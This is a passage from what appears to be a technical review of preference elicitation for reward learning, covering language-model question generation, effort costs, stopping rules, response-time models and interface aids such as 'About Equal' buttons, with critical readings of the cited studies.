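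Mistral 7B did well here, although it was useless as a filter, so inferring what people want from their instructions is evidently a different skill from judging which questions they can answer. GPT-4o mini did badly in HomeGrid because it misread some of the instructions and inferred very wrong weights.

As the number of answers grew, B-REX caught up with MAPLE in routing accuracy. The direction of MAPLE's weights hardly changed after the initial instructions, and the researchers suggest that the comparisons mainly corrected the size of the weights. This limits how much MAPLE could gain from better questions, at least when the instructions are as good as the simulated ones.

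MAPLE was most accurate with the filter in both benchmarks, by a clear margin in routing and a modest one in HomeGrid. The success rates in routing correspond to about 17 usable answers from 30 questions with the filter and 13 without it.

HomeGrid had a lower starting point. The user could answer 46% of random pairs but only about 20% of the top-ranked ones, or 6 out of 30. Gemini's rates predict an improvement to about 30%, or 9 out of 30. Mahmud and colleagues report a gain of one to three answers, which was too small to make much difference to accuracy. (The preprint puts the gain at two or three.)

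Simulated users provided all the answers, explanations and remarks about difficulty in these experiments. The published abstract describes an improvement in "humans' ability to answer queries", but the researchers leave user studies to future work. The simulation favours MAPLE in two ways. The researchers generated the instructions from the true weights, so the users always knew what they wanted. And a single rule determined which questions were too hard, so the language model had only one cause of difficulty to recognise. A real driver might struggle with one question because the routes are too similar and another because the map is too small, or skip a question because of an interruption without saying why.

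Remarks could also make the filter avoid a subject. If a user says they can't judge scenery from a map, the model may reject every pair that differs in scenery. The planner would then rely on its first guess about how much scenery matters to them. This may be the best policy if the user can't answer such questions, but if they only disliked one particular map, the planner would miss a preference they could easily have expressed. MAPLE keeps every remark on record, whether or not it still applies.

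### Language models that write the questions

MAPLE chooses among pairs that already exist. A language model can also write the question itself, which allows it to change the wording, the length and the subject. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They had GPT-4 question people in three ways:

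- by inventing examples for them to judge, such as an article about yoga and mental health that they might like to read
- with yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoy articles about health
- with open-ended questions, such as what hobbies they have and why they enjoy them.

The researchers gave GPT-4 the conversation so far and asked for the most informative next question. For yes-or-no and open-ended questions, they also asked for the question to be "bite-sized" and free of unexplained jargon. They relied on GPT-4 to follow these instructions, and it did not calculate information gain or estimate how hard a question would be for the particular person.

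They recruited 388 people for three tasks: recommending articles, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Some participants spent up to five minutes answering questions. They then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from the conversation. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead, and for the article task some labelled articles from an existing collection.

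Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in every task, although the difference was not statistically significant for the bread task. For articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than labelling existing articles. Methods that learned quickly scored higher, but the measure left out the time participants spent waiting for GPT-4.

Participants also rated, on a 7-point scale, how mentally demanding the session was. They generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge examples or say yes or no. These ratings are direct evidence that the form of a question affects effort, although one rating per session can't show which questions were hard.

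The study also casts doubt on how much a system can rely on initial instructions. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one that ended in .edu. In the email task, predictions based on people's written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions without any information about the person, though the difference may have been due to chance.

Li and colleagues tried replacing the participants with language models that played assigned characters. This worked well for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral questions. Simulated users may therefore be a reasonable substitute in some subjects but not in others, and the only way to find out which is to test with people.

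#### Combining information gain with a language model

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, a system that divides the work differently. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. A Bayesian learner then searches all possible pairs for the one with the highest information gain. Finally, GPT-4 turns that pair into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option.

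To keep the questions manageable, each option contains exactly two of the ten features, which gives 45 options and 990 possible pairs of options. In preliminary tests, Handa and colleagues found that this arrangement gave the best balance between mental effort and information. It limits how many things a person has to weigh at once, which information gain doesn't account for. But the limit is the same for everyone, whereas MAPLE's filter can adjust to what a particular user finds hard.

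An informative pair is of little use if people don't understand the question. About 40 people tested each version of the system, answering questions for up to five minutes and then choosing between real *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's questions led to better predictions than comparisons that GPT-4 wrote without the Bayesian learner. When participants had to interpret the lists of features themselves, the predictions became significantly worse, even though the system still chose the pairs by information gain. One participant admitted to being "thoroughly confused".

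Participants reported similar mental demand for all versions. Handa and colleagues take this to mean that OPEN's questions were no harder than the others. But the rating may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference, since participants gave similar ratings even to the version that people struggled to understand. Each participant used only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

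The researchers also asked people to rank the features by importance, but the rankings predicted poorly which articles people chose. This is partly because a ranking does not show how much more one feature matters than another, and OPEN's predictions got worse when the researchers reduced its weights to a ranking. People may know the order of their priorities but be unable to state the weights, whereas MAPLE's simulated users could in effect state them from the start.

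In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) calculate information gain from a language model's predictions of how someone might answer. They report substantial improvements over simply prompting the model for good questions, in the game 20 Questions and in inferring people's preferences. As with ensembles of reward networks, overconfident predictions can make a hard question look easy.

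Prompted models can also waste questions more obviously, by repeating them. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) includes a simulated conversation in which GPT-3.5 received a positive answer, asked a narrower question on the same subject and then repeated it word for word. A participant in the study by Handa and colleagues complained about the same thing.

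#### Adapting to the person

Later work pays more attention to whether people can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper about programming assistants that ask for missing information, contrasts two kinds of question. A request for "more details" is easy to answer but gives little guidance, while a question about the internal state of a cache manager might be useful, but most users couldn't answer it. The researchers look for general differences between answerable and unanswerable questions instead of modelling each user's expertise. A rule based on these differences can be used from the first question, but it will sometimes withhold a technical question from an expert who could answer it.

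Another option is to train the assistant to follow preferences about the questions themselves. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), one type of user wants each question to be one short sentence, another wants plenty of context, and a third will answer only at the beginning. An assistant loses a little reward if it gives too little context to someone who wants it. These preferences are the same kind of information as the remarks about difficulty in MAPLE, but here the assistant learns how to act on them during training.

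Some evidence suggests that such preferences depend more on the person than on the task. In the first of two studies in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), people's reactions to being questioned differed more between users than between tasks. Three of the participants then used the system for their own work over three days, in at least six sessions each. For the first three sessions, the system had no profile of how each person liked to be asked. The researchers set it up this way to study how such preferences develop, but three people are too few to show whether a profile reduces effort.

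The best kind of question can change during a conversation. In a preliminary study for *When and How to Ask* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, people with vague wishes usually preferred questions about attributes, such as a film's genre. As their wishes became more specific, they increasingly preferred questions about particular items. So someone who says early on that specific films are hard to compare might find it easier later in the conversation.

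### Measuring the effort of words and comparisons

If people can explain what they want, they may not need to compare pairs at all. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) measured how much effort people needed to express their preferences in three different ways. The participants were 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis, for whom answering many questions can be physically exhausting. They watched videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen, and expressed preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them of what it was doing. Each participant tried all three methods, in varying order.

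| Method | Average time | Amount completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire with fixed levels | 4 min 10 s | All seven situations |
| Comparing pairs | 30 min (the limit) | About 41 of 153 comparisons |
| Free comments, spoken or typed | 6 min 16 s | 73 words on average |

Free comments scored better than comparisons on every part of the NASA Task Load Index. They took two minutes longer than the questionnaire but felt less mentally and physically demanding than it did. Their average effort and frustration scores were slightly higher than the questionnaire's. The researchers attribute this to one participant who was still exhausted from just having finished the comparisons. Without that participant, both averages were lower than the questionnaire's.

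The study shows how tiring comparisons can become, but it is a poor test of well-chosen ones. Its comparison method was designed to cover every pair, not to pick informative ones. At the participants' pace of about 44 seconds per pair, ten comparisons would have taken a little over seven minutes, not much longer than the free comments. Shankar and colleagues argue that even active selection is too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they did not include it in the experiment. They also didn't test whether the three methods captured people's preferences equally well, so the free comments may have been less accurate, even though they took less effort.

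## Treating human effort as a price

Information gain gives a five-second question the same score as a five-minute one if their answers are equally informative. To save people time, the learner also has to penalize each question for the time it takes to answer.

### Subtracting the cost or dividing by it

A learner can combine information and cost in two ways:

score = information gain − cost

score = information gain / cost

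Bıyık and colleagues subtract the effort a question takes from the information it provides, which requires expressing effort in bits. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues divide the information by the effort and call the result the information rate, which is in bits per second if effort is measured as time.

The two scores can lead to different choices of question. Suppose the route planner can either play videos of two drives or show one-line descriptions of two roads, and its designer treats each second of the user's time as worth 0.01 bits.

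| Question | Information gain (bits) | Time (seconds) | Gain minus cost | Bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two videos | 0.7 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.035 |
| Two descriptions | 0.2 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.050 |

A planner that subtracts effort from information shows the videos, and one that divides information by effort shows the descriptions. The better choice depends on what other questions are available. In 20 seconds the user could answer five questions about descriptions, which would yield 1 bit if each were as informative as the first. But if only one pair of descriptions is worth asking about, the planner learns more from the videos.

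The disagreement comes from the low price. The descriptions yield 0.05 bits per second, so each second spent on something else forgoes 0.05 bits. At that price, the videos score 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3 and the descriptions score 0, so subtraction also selects the descriptions. Dividing by the cost is therefore equivalent to subtracting it at the best rate currently available. Division suits a session of fixed length with plenty of good questions, but it doesn't show when to stop, because a rate cannot fall below zero.

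The time counted for each question should include any time the user spends waiting for it. If the planner needs 10 seconds to find each question, the videos take 30 seconds in total and the descriptions take 14. The rates become 0.023 and 0.014 bits per second, and the videos are better under both scores.

A price can also stand for something other than time. In one set of simulations, Bıyık and colleagues charged more for questions that were hard to interpret:

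cost = ε − largest feature difference + second-largest feature difference

Here ε is a constant, and each difference is an absolute value. Comparing two throws that differ by 3 in flips and by 1 in height is assigned an effort of ε − 2, while comparing two that differ by 3 in both is assigned ε. This steers the learner towards pairs with one dominant difference. But the formula doesn't account for which option each difference favours. It assigns the same effort to comparing two roads whether one is 3 points better on both speed and scenery, or 3 points better on speed and 3 points worse on scenery. Shubatt and Yang found, however, that people rarely make mistakes when one option is better on everything.

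### Measuring information per second

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated human effort from response times measured in the word task described earlier, where the learner has to find the boundary between positive and negative words. To reach 75% accuracy with lists of four words, the learner needed 1,310 labels (about 95 minutes), 468 selections of one word (51 minutes) or 191 rankings (55 minutes).

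The response times come from a study on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Each person picked from 20 lists and ranked another 20, with two to eight words per list. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed an attention check, which left 83 people for picking and 63 for ranking. They then fitted a straight line to each set of times, where n is the number of words:

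seconds to pick a word = 4.01 + 0.63n

seconds to rank the list = −0.32 + 4.41n

On average, an extra word adds little to the time for picking but more than four seconds to the time for ranking. Individual times varied widely, and the number of words explained only 11% of the variation for picking and 37% for ranking.

The researchers also tested whether questions took longer late in the learning process, when they expected the learner to ask about words closer to the boundary. After they accounted for the number of words, the stage of learning made no measurable difference, so a designer can estimate effort just by counting words. This result is surprising because theories of decision-making predict that close choices are slow. Reading and clicking may have taken up most of the time, and the stage of learning is only an indirect measure of difficulty.

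To calculate the rate, the learner also needs the information gain for each kind of question. Recalculating it for every list length before each question would be slow. But the ratios of information gain between the kinds of question stayed roughly constant during learning, so the researchers estimated them once and reused them.

For picking, the rate was highest with three words. Picking from ten words taught the learner more per answer than picking from three, but the learner's error fell more slowly per minute. For ranking, the rate kept rising up to ten words, the longest list considered, and ranking ten words was the best option overall. The result depends on the interface and on how consistent people are. With a different set of assumed response times, picking one of two words was best. Longer lists add less information when the answers are noisy.

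#### How much time the method saves

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues claim that choosing questions by information rate cuts learning time by more than 57% compared with actively chosen labels. With lists of four words, the reduction is about 47% for picking and 42% for ranking. The 57% figure appears to refer to rankings of ten words, which were not timed in the study. The formula predicts about 44 seconds for such a ranking, but this extrapolates from lists of up to eight words, and people might slow down more on longer lists than it predicts.

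The labelling time is even less certain, because the researchers do not report timing anyone on plain labels. Their figure of 4.37 seconds equals the average of the two formulas' results for a one-word list (4.64 and 4.09 seconds), so it may also be an extrapolation. If people could label a word in 2.3 seconds, making 468 selections would save no time over giving 1,310 labels.

The difference between picking and ranking is too small to settle which is faster. The researchers also report rounder figures of about 500 selections and 196 rankings, which would take about 54 and 57 minutes. However, the calculated rates are higher for ranking than for picking when the lists are the same length. A question with more bits per second does not necessarily raise accuracy faster, because some of those bits concern parts of the boundary with few words nearby.

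Simulated annotators gave all the answers used for learning. For each word, the researchers drew a random score from a distribution with the same average and spread as existing human ratings, then used the scores to label, pick or rank the words. The simulation reflects real disagreement about words, but not fatigue or the mistakes people might make when sorting a long list.

In the simulations, a learner given random words needed more than 2,000 labels, about 700 selections or 315 rankings to reach 75% accuracy. Choosing the words actively reduced each number by roughly a third. In a similar test on landscape photographs, ranking required 84% fewer answers than labelling to reach 63% accuracy, but the researchers did not time anyone on photographs.

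The task is classification, not reward learning. The learner only has to place words on the correct side of a boundary, whereas a route planner has to estimate how much speed a user would give up for scenery. Words are also much quicker to read than robot videos are to watch. Dividing information by measured time carries over to reward learning, but the best list length and the time saved may differ.

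### When to stop asking

Because Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost, they can stop asking questions when even the best one available has a negative score. They present a proof that this stopping rule is optimal, meaning that no further series of questions could be worth its total cost.

The proof adds up the information from a series of questions, counting for each one only what it adds to the answers before it. Since each answer depends only on the person's weights and the current question, earlier answers cannot, on average, increase the information a later question adds. The total is therefore at most the sum of what each question would yield if asked now. If every question's cost exceeds what it would yield now, the total cost of the series must also exceed the information it yields.

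The argument is correct for a list of questions fixed in advance, but its "on average" claim does not cover this learner, which chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. An answer can make one question more informative and another less. A learner that can choose asks a question only when the earlier answers have made it worthwhile, while a learner with a fixed list has to ask the next question either way.

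For example, suppose a route planner's user is equally likely to drive an electric or a petrol car. Asking which one they drive yields 1 bit of information and takes 1.1 units of effort. The planner could also ask whether they prefer a fast charging station or a cheap one. Electric drivers are equally likely to prefer either and answer accordingly, while petrol drivers answer at random. The charging question takes 0.6 units of effort and yields 0.5 bits at first, but 1 bit once the planner knows that the user drives an electric car. A similar question about petrol stations works the same way for petrol drivers.

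| Plan | Expected information (bits) | Expected cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask only about the car | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Ask only about charging | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Ask about the car, then always about charging | 1.5 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Ask about the car, then about charging only if it is electric | 1.5 | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| Ask about the car, then ask the question that fits it | 2.0 | 1.7 | +0.3 |

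Each question loses 0.1 when asked alone, so under the rule the planner stops immediately. But asking about the car and then asking the question that matches the answer gains 0.3. The third row shows why the proof does not account for this gain. A fixed list includes the charging question for every user, and it is wasted on half of them.

The same property of information gain led the researchers to withdraw their guarantee for learners that look one question ahead. Half of the stopping result still holds. If some question has a positive score, asking it is better than stopping immediately. The rule can therefore make a learner stop too early, but the learner will not continue too long if the price of effort and the model of the person are right.

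One remedy is to look two questions ahead before stopping. With 100 trajectories, there are 4,950 possible first questions, two answers to each, and 4,950 possible second questions, or about 49 million combinations. Searching them all before every question would be too slow, but the learner only needs to do it when no single question is worth the effort of answering. It could also limit the search to a few first questions that separate types of user.

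Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule on simulated users. For each of 100 users, they found the value of ε at which the best score would have reached zero just as learning levelled off. They then used the average of these values for 100 new users. In all four domains, the learner stopped close to the point where the total of information minus cost was highest. The results were similar when every question had the same cost.

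The test shows that a single price can work for many simulated users. The researchers chose that price to match the point where learning levelled off, so the test doesn't show that it reflects anyone's time or patience. Their human participants answered a fixed number of questions, so we also don't know whether people would want to stop when learning levels off.

### Response time as data

A slow answer takes more of the person's time, but the delay may also indicate how strong their preference is. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, which represents a decision as a running total that starts at zero, rises with evidence for option A and falls with evidence for option B. The total drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in reward, with random fluctuations. The person picks A if the total reaches an upper boundary a first, and B if it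 reaches a lower boundary −a first.

If A leads by d in reward, the model gives these results:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ad))

average decision time = (a/d) × tanh(ad), or a² for an exact tie

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A cautious person has boundaries further apart, so they choose more slowly and more consistently. When a = ½, the first formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

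| Lead of the better option | Chance of picking it | Average decision time compared with a tie | Information from the choice alone compared with a tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% | 18% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% | 1% |
| 12 | 99.999% | 17% | less than 0.01% |

"Information" in the last column means information about the size of the lead, and it follows the p(1 − p) factor from conjoint analysis. A learner that records only choices can hardly distinguish a lead of 6 from a lead of 12, because the person picks the better option almost every time in both cases. But the decision takes half as long at a lead of 12 as at a lead of 6.

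The model also changes the estimated effort of answering each question. Query B from the earlier examples, a large trade-off between speed and scenery, gives about six times as much information per answer as query D, a smaller version of the same trade-off. People should also decide faster on query B, so it gives more than nine times as much information per second of deciding. The advantage is smaller when reading time is also counted.

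#### Using time to find the best option

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used this model to learn from both choices and response times. A preference-based bandit compares options through repeated questions, here to find the best one before a time limit. In their example, an online shop's customers skip nearly every product. The choices are almost all the same, but a customer who hesitates before skipping probably came closer to buying.

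Their method follows from dividing one average by another. If picking A counts as +1 and picking B as −1, then

d/a = average choice / average decision time

Suppose a user picks the motorway nine times out of ten in two different comparisons. If each motorway choice counts as 1 and each alternative as -1, the average choice is 0.8 in both. The decisions take 2 seconds on average in the first comparison and 4 seconds in the second. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives 0.4 and 0.2, so the learner estimates that the first preference is twice as strong. It calculates this ratio for every pair the user has compared, then finds the reward weights that best fit the ratios.

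The researchers fitted the model to each participant in three existing datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated the learning process with the fitted values. The learner divided the available time into phases and dropped the worst-looking options after each phase. It picked the wrong final option less often when it used both choices and response times than when it used choices alone.

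They also tried a learner that used only choices and concentrated on close pairs, where choices are most informative. The learner did well in an artificial test, at least for moderately strong preferences, but in that test it knew the true weights and every question took the same amount of time. In the simulations based on human data, it did worse than learners that did not seek out close pairs, because it had to guess which pairs were close and those pairs used up more of the time limit.

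#### Larger datasets and groups of people

In many projects, nobody repeats the same question often enough to calculate an average time for it. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore extended the approach to passively collected data and to reward functions that are neural networks. The learner first predicts the average decision time for each pair, but a poor prediction could distort the rewards. To limit the damage, they train the network to minimise

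(choice − (T − t) × r₀ − t × r)²

where T is the actual decision time, t is the predicted average, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the lead, and r is the estimate that training improves. When r₀ is close to r, the terms containing t nearly cancel, so a mistake in the predicted time does little harm.

For a single pair, their result implies that as one option's lead grows, the information from choice and time together falls only as fast as the decision time. At a lead of 6, it is 33% of its value for a tie, compared with 1% for the choice alone. They tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images generated from text, and it estimated rewards more accurately than a method using only choices. However, the researchers generated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model, so the test assumes that the model describes people correctly.

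Response times may also help when many people contribute answers anonymously. Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A by 1 point and 25% prefer answer B by 6 points. Under the model, A wins about 55% of the comparisons, although B leads by 0.75 points on average. A learner trained only on choices would therefore rank A higher. But the people who strongly prefer B decide quickly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that weights each choice by its response time to recover the average preference. With enough people, the formula works even if each person answers only once.

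They report that the method also did well on a dataset of choices between payments at different dates, where an estimate from choices alone stayed biased. The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary a. If some people are more cautious than others, their slowness looks like indifference, so their preferences get too little weight. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) likewise concludes that response times provide information that choices don't when a learner has to adapt to new kinds of people, but it assumes that several annotators have identical preferences.

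#### Why a quick answer is not always a strong preference

*ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to train reward models but acknowledges that response times have a complex relationship with preference strength. Someone who can't tell two robot movements apart may guess immediately. A single fast guess looks like a strong preference, but if the person answers the same question many times, the guesses will cancel out and the average choice will be close to zero.

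Slow answers can mislead too. In Shubatt and Yang's example of phone plans, two savings are similar, but seeing one of them takes arithmetic. The drift-diffusion model has no separate term for arithmetic, so a learner using it would infer a weaker preference from the longer response time. The learner would make the same mistake if a phone call interrupted the person. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that attention varies among crowdsourced participants, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable response times.

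Every response time also includes the time needed to take in the options. Li, Zhang and colleagues assumed that this time is constant for each person, and found that not knowing it hardly affected their results. But Sawarni and colleagues point out that for language it may depend on the text. If one pair of chatbot answers is three times as long as another, the difference in reading time could easily be greater than any difference in decision time.

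According to Echenique and colleagues, the standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times, although recording them would require little extra equipment or software. To make the times usable, developers would also need to record when annotators finish reading, or at least how long each answer is, because a few seconds of hesitation would be almost impossible to detect in a total that includes several minutes of reading.

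## Making the same question easier to answer

Most of the methods so far reduce effort by changing which pair a person sees. A designer can also keep the same pair and make the question easier to answer. Suppose a household robot shows its owner arm movements at 4.9 and 5.1 m/s. A better selection rule would replace them with movements at 3 and 7 m/s, while an "About Equal" button would keep the original pair and let the owner answer truthfully.

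Making a question easier to answer matters because the learner sometimes needs a hard one. To learn how much speed a user would give up for scenery, a route planner must eventually show a fast road and a scenic one. The help can be simple. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) gave participants a button that restarts both videos together, to make them easier to compare. Many studies change both the pair of options and the help at once, though, so it is hard to tell which made a difference.

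### The "About Equal" option

Bıyık and colleagues adapted their "About Equal" formula, with its threshold δ for the smallest perceptible difference in reward, from a model that K. S. Krishnan published in 1977. The chance that the person declares a tie is

P(About Equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(person prefers A) × P(person prefers B)

The product of the two probabilities is largest when the options are equally good, and it shrinks as either one pulls ahead.

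A declared tie can teach the learner something that a single forced choice cannot. Suppose the route planner adds a third hypothesis, that its user values speed and scenery equally (weights of 0.5 and 0.5). It then asks query B, in which road 1 is 5 points better on speed and 5 points worse on scenery. With δ = 1, the chances of each answer are:

| The user values | Road 1 | About Equal | Road 2 |
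| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed more | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Both equally | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Scenery more | 2% | 10% | 88% |

If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, an answer of "About Equal" raises the probability of "both equally" from 33% to 70%. Without the button, that probability stays at 33% whichever road the user picks, and the planner would need several conflicting answers to identify a balanced user. The button raises the information gain of this query from 0.48 to 0.63 bits. Answering "About Equal" for two identical roads still provides no information, because all three types of user are equally likely to give that answer.

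In the 2019 simulations, the tie button consistently reduced wrong answers with both information gain and volume removal, and learning was faster. Some of the reduction in errors follows from the formula. When one option leads by 1, a forced choice is right 73% of the time and wrong 27%. With the button, 50% of answers are right, 12% are wrong and 38% are ties. People make fewer choices, but 81% of those choices are right.

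Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested whether ties were useful. In one version of the simulation, the learner updated its weights after each "About Equal" answer. In the other, it ignored the answer and removed the query from the pool to avoid repeating it. Using the ties improved learning in the driving, throwing and reaching tasks but made very little difference in the abstract linear system. Discarding ties avoids some errors but loses information the person has already given.

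When the reason a person declined to choose is unknown, discarding the question is safer than recording a tie. If someone skips query B because the map is too small to judge the scenery, recording a tie will wrongly suggest that they probably value speed and scenery equally. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't tell" would avoid this mistake. Bıyık and colleagues (2020) suggest further answers, such as liking or disliking both options, and note that each would need a better model of how people choose.

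The evidence that real people find the button helpful is indirect. In the 2019 user studies, participants had to choose every time. Wilde and colleagues did test the button with people, but they compared it with a slider that shows how strongly a person prefers one option, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Their participants, 18 in one experiment and 14 in another, taught a robot to serve a drink. They found the three-button version slightly easier than the slider (p < 0.01) and about as expressive.

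The robot learned more from the slider. After ten queries, it could predict a participant's further answers significantly better, although those answers also came from a slider, which may have favoured the slider version. Participants' ratings of the behaviour the robot had learned did not differ significantly between the two versions. Adding answer options can make a question easier, as "About Equal" does by sparing people a decision, or harder, as a slider does by making them also judge how strong their preference is.

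### Pairs with one main difference

People may find it easier to compare two options that differ in only one important respect. Bıyık and colleagues favour such pairs by subtracting an interpretability penalty from information gain. Although this is another way to choose a query, it also makes the query easier to explain, because the interface only needs to show how the options differ, for example, that one throw goes higher.

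The drawback is that such pairs reveal little about trade-offs. Suppose two roads differ only by 5 points of speed. Someone who values speed more picks the faster road 98% of the time, but someone who values scenery more still picks it 73% of the time, because everyone in this example likes speed to some degree. The information gain is 0.11 bits, compared with 0.71 for query B. But query B has a second feature difference that is just as large, so its cost is 5 units higher. A learner that subtracts the unscaled cost from the information gain therefore asks the speed-only question, even though it is less informative.

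A designer could scale the cost down, but choosing the scale requires knowing how much easier one-feature questions are for people. Bıyık and colleagues tested the cost only on simulated users, for whom a question with one dominant difference is no easier than any other with the same gap in reward.

### Asking which feature mattered

A follow-up question can make an easy comparison more informative. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people which of two driving trajectories they preferred and then which feature was most responsible. They assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

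P(person names feature f) ∝ e^(β × |weight of f × difference in f|)

(The formula as printed takes the absolute value of the difference but not of the weight, so a feature the person strongly dislikes would be the least likely to be named. The version that Basu and colleagues fitted to real answers takes the absolute value of the whole product.)

In query C, road 1 is 3 points better on both speed and scenery, so everyone prefers it and the comparison has an information gain of zero. But if β = 1, a user who values speed more answers the second question with "speed" 86% of the time, while a user who values scenery more does so 14% of the time. The second question therefore adds 0.41 bits, even though the roads are very easy to compare. Users do have to know why they prefer road 1, which may be harder than knowing that they prefer it.

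In simulations with seven driving features and 20 sets of true weights, the learner estimated the weights more accurately when it asked both questions than when it asked only for comparisons. This was still true when the simulated users sometimes named the wrong feature.

Surprisingly, a few real people in a pilot study made much more consistent comparisons when they were also asked the feature question. Basu and colleagues estimated β at 5.65 with the feature question and 1.6 without it. If one option's reward is higher by 1, these values mean that a person picks it 99.6% of the time with the feature question and 83% of the time without it.

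They offer two explanations. When the learner planned to ask about features, it chose different pairs, and the options in those pairs differed in very few features. Most participants also felt that thinking about features had made them better at comparing. The pilot can't separate these effects because it didn't test the same pairs with and without the follow-up.

Basu and colleagues also let simulated users skip the feature question when every feature contributed about equally. When a user skipped it, the learner used only the answer to the comparison. The table shows the results for one set of true weights after 40 queries.

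| Version | Probability the learner gave to weights close to the true ones |
| --- | --- |
| Users must always name a feature | 0.6 |
| Users can skip | 0.8 |
| Users can skip, and the learner predicts skips when it chooses queries | 0.23 |

The last row was unexpected, because a better model of the user should help. The researchers suspect that their selection rule, volume removal, interacts badly with the prediction. Their learner also never learned from skips, although in the simulation a skip meant that the features contributed almost equally.

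In the main user study, 10 students with driving experience each answered 20 queries with the feature question and 20 without it. They then compared the driving styles learned from each set of answers, and chose the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated the feature questions as useful and said they would answer them despite the extra work.

The follow-up adds work, because 20 queries, each with a follow-up, require up to 40 answers. Basu and colleagues counted queries but did not report how long people took to answer them, so the study shows that the follow-up makes each query more valuable, not that it reduces the total work. The approach also requires features that people can understand, which rules out many that a neural network learns.

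### Questions that show what the robot has learned

A question can be confusing because the person doesn't know why the robot is asking it. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) describe a robot that has learned to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height, it might show its owner one low movement that stacks the dishes and one high movement that doesn't. The owner would reasonably conclude that the robot still can't stack. Bıyık and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that even easy-to-answer questions may mislead people in this way when they are chosen by information gain.

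Habibian and colleagues add a term to the score:

score = information gain + λ × P(person correctly infers what the robot has learned)

To calculate the second term, the robot works out the average and spread of each feature in the behaviour it would currently choose. It assumes that people expect its questions to resemble this behaviour. For example, its planned movements might all stack the dishes correctly but have an average height of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A question with heights of 0.2 and 0.8, in which both movements stack the dishes, has exactly the same average and spread. The owner can tell from it that height is the only open issue. As the robot learns more, the information gain of every question falls, so the second term increasingly determines what it asks.

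With λ = 1, simulated users learned much more about the robot, and the robot learned their preferences as quickly as with information gain alone. The users also answered "I don't know" slightly less often, although completely random questions were easier still. (This "I don't know" followed the "About Equal" formula with δ = 1, so it covered ties and no other kind of doubt.)

In a study with a physical robot, 10 people taught it three tasks with eight questions each, once with the combined score and once with information gain alone. They found the questions from the combined score easier to answer and more focused (p < 0.01 for both). Their ratings of the final behaviour did not differ significantly between the two methods.

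The combined score may reduce the number of questions people answer more than it reduces the difficulty of each one. In a second study, another 10 people could stop teaching the dish-stacking robot whenever they thought it was ready. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. Participants stopped after about six questions with the combined score. With information gain alone, they answered all twelve because they never felt confident enough to stop. The robot could also stop asking automatically, but people might not trust it if it stops before they can see that it has learned enough.

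Some participants were still unsure what to focus on, for example when one movement had the right height but failed to stack the dishes and the other stacked them at the wrong height. The researchers had expected them to choose according to which preference mattered more to them. In an online survey, 50 people were equally able to work out what the robot had learned whether its questions covered one feature at a time or all of them at once. But the survey didn't ask people to choose between the movements, so it doesn't show that they would find such trade-offs easy to judge.

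### Telling people what to look at

One participant in an earlier robot study wished the robot would say how its options differed, for example, which movement avoided collisions better. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested a similar idea with a robot that names the feature it needs to learn about. The study separates the effect of better questions from the effect of an explanation.

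The robot begins with demonstrations in which the person has neglected some features. Someone guiding an arm that carries coffee might keep the cup upright but forget about its distance from a colleague. A method from the group's earlier work looks for statistical signs of neglect in the demonstrations, and a language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then corrects its prior:

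- For well-taught features, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For poorly taught features, it discards the estimate and makes the prior flat, so that no weight starts out favoured.
- For irrelevant features, it assumes that the weight is close to zero, and assumes this more firmly if the language model judged the feature irrelevant more consistently across ten requests.

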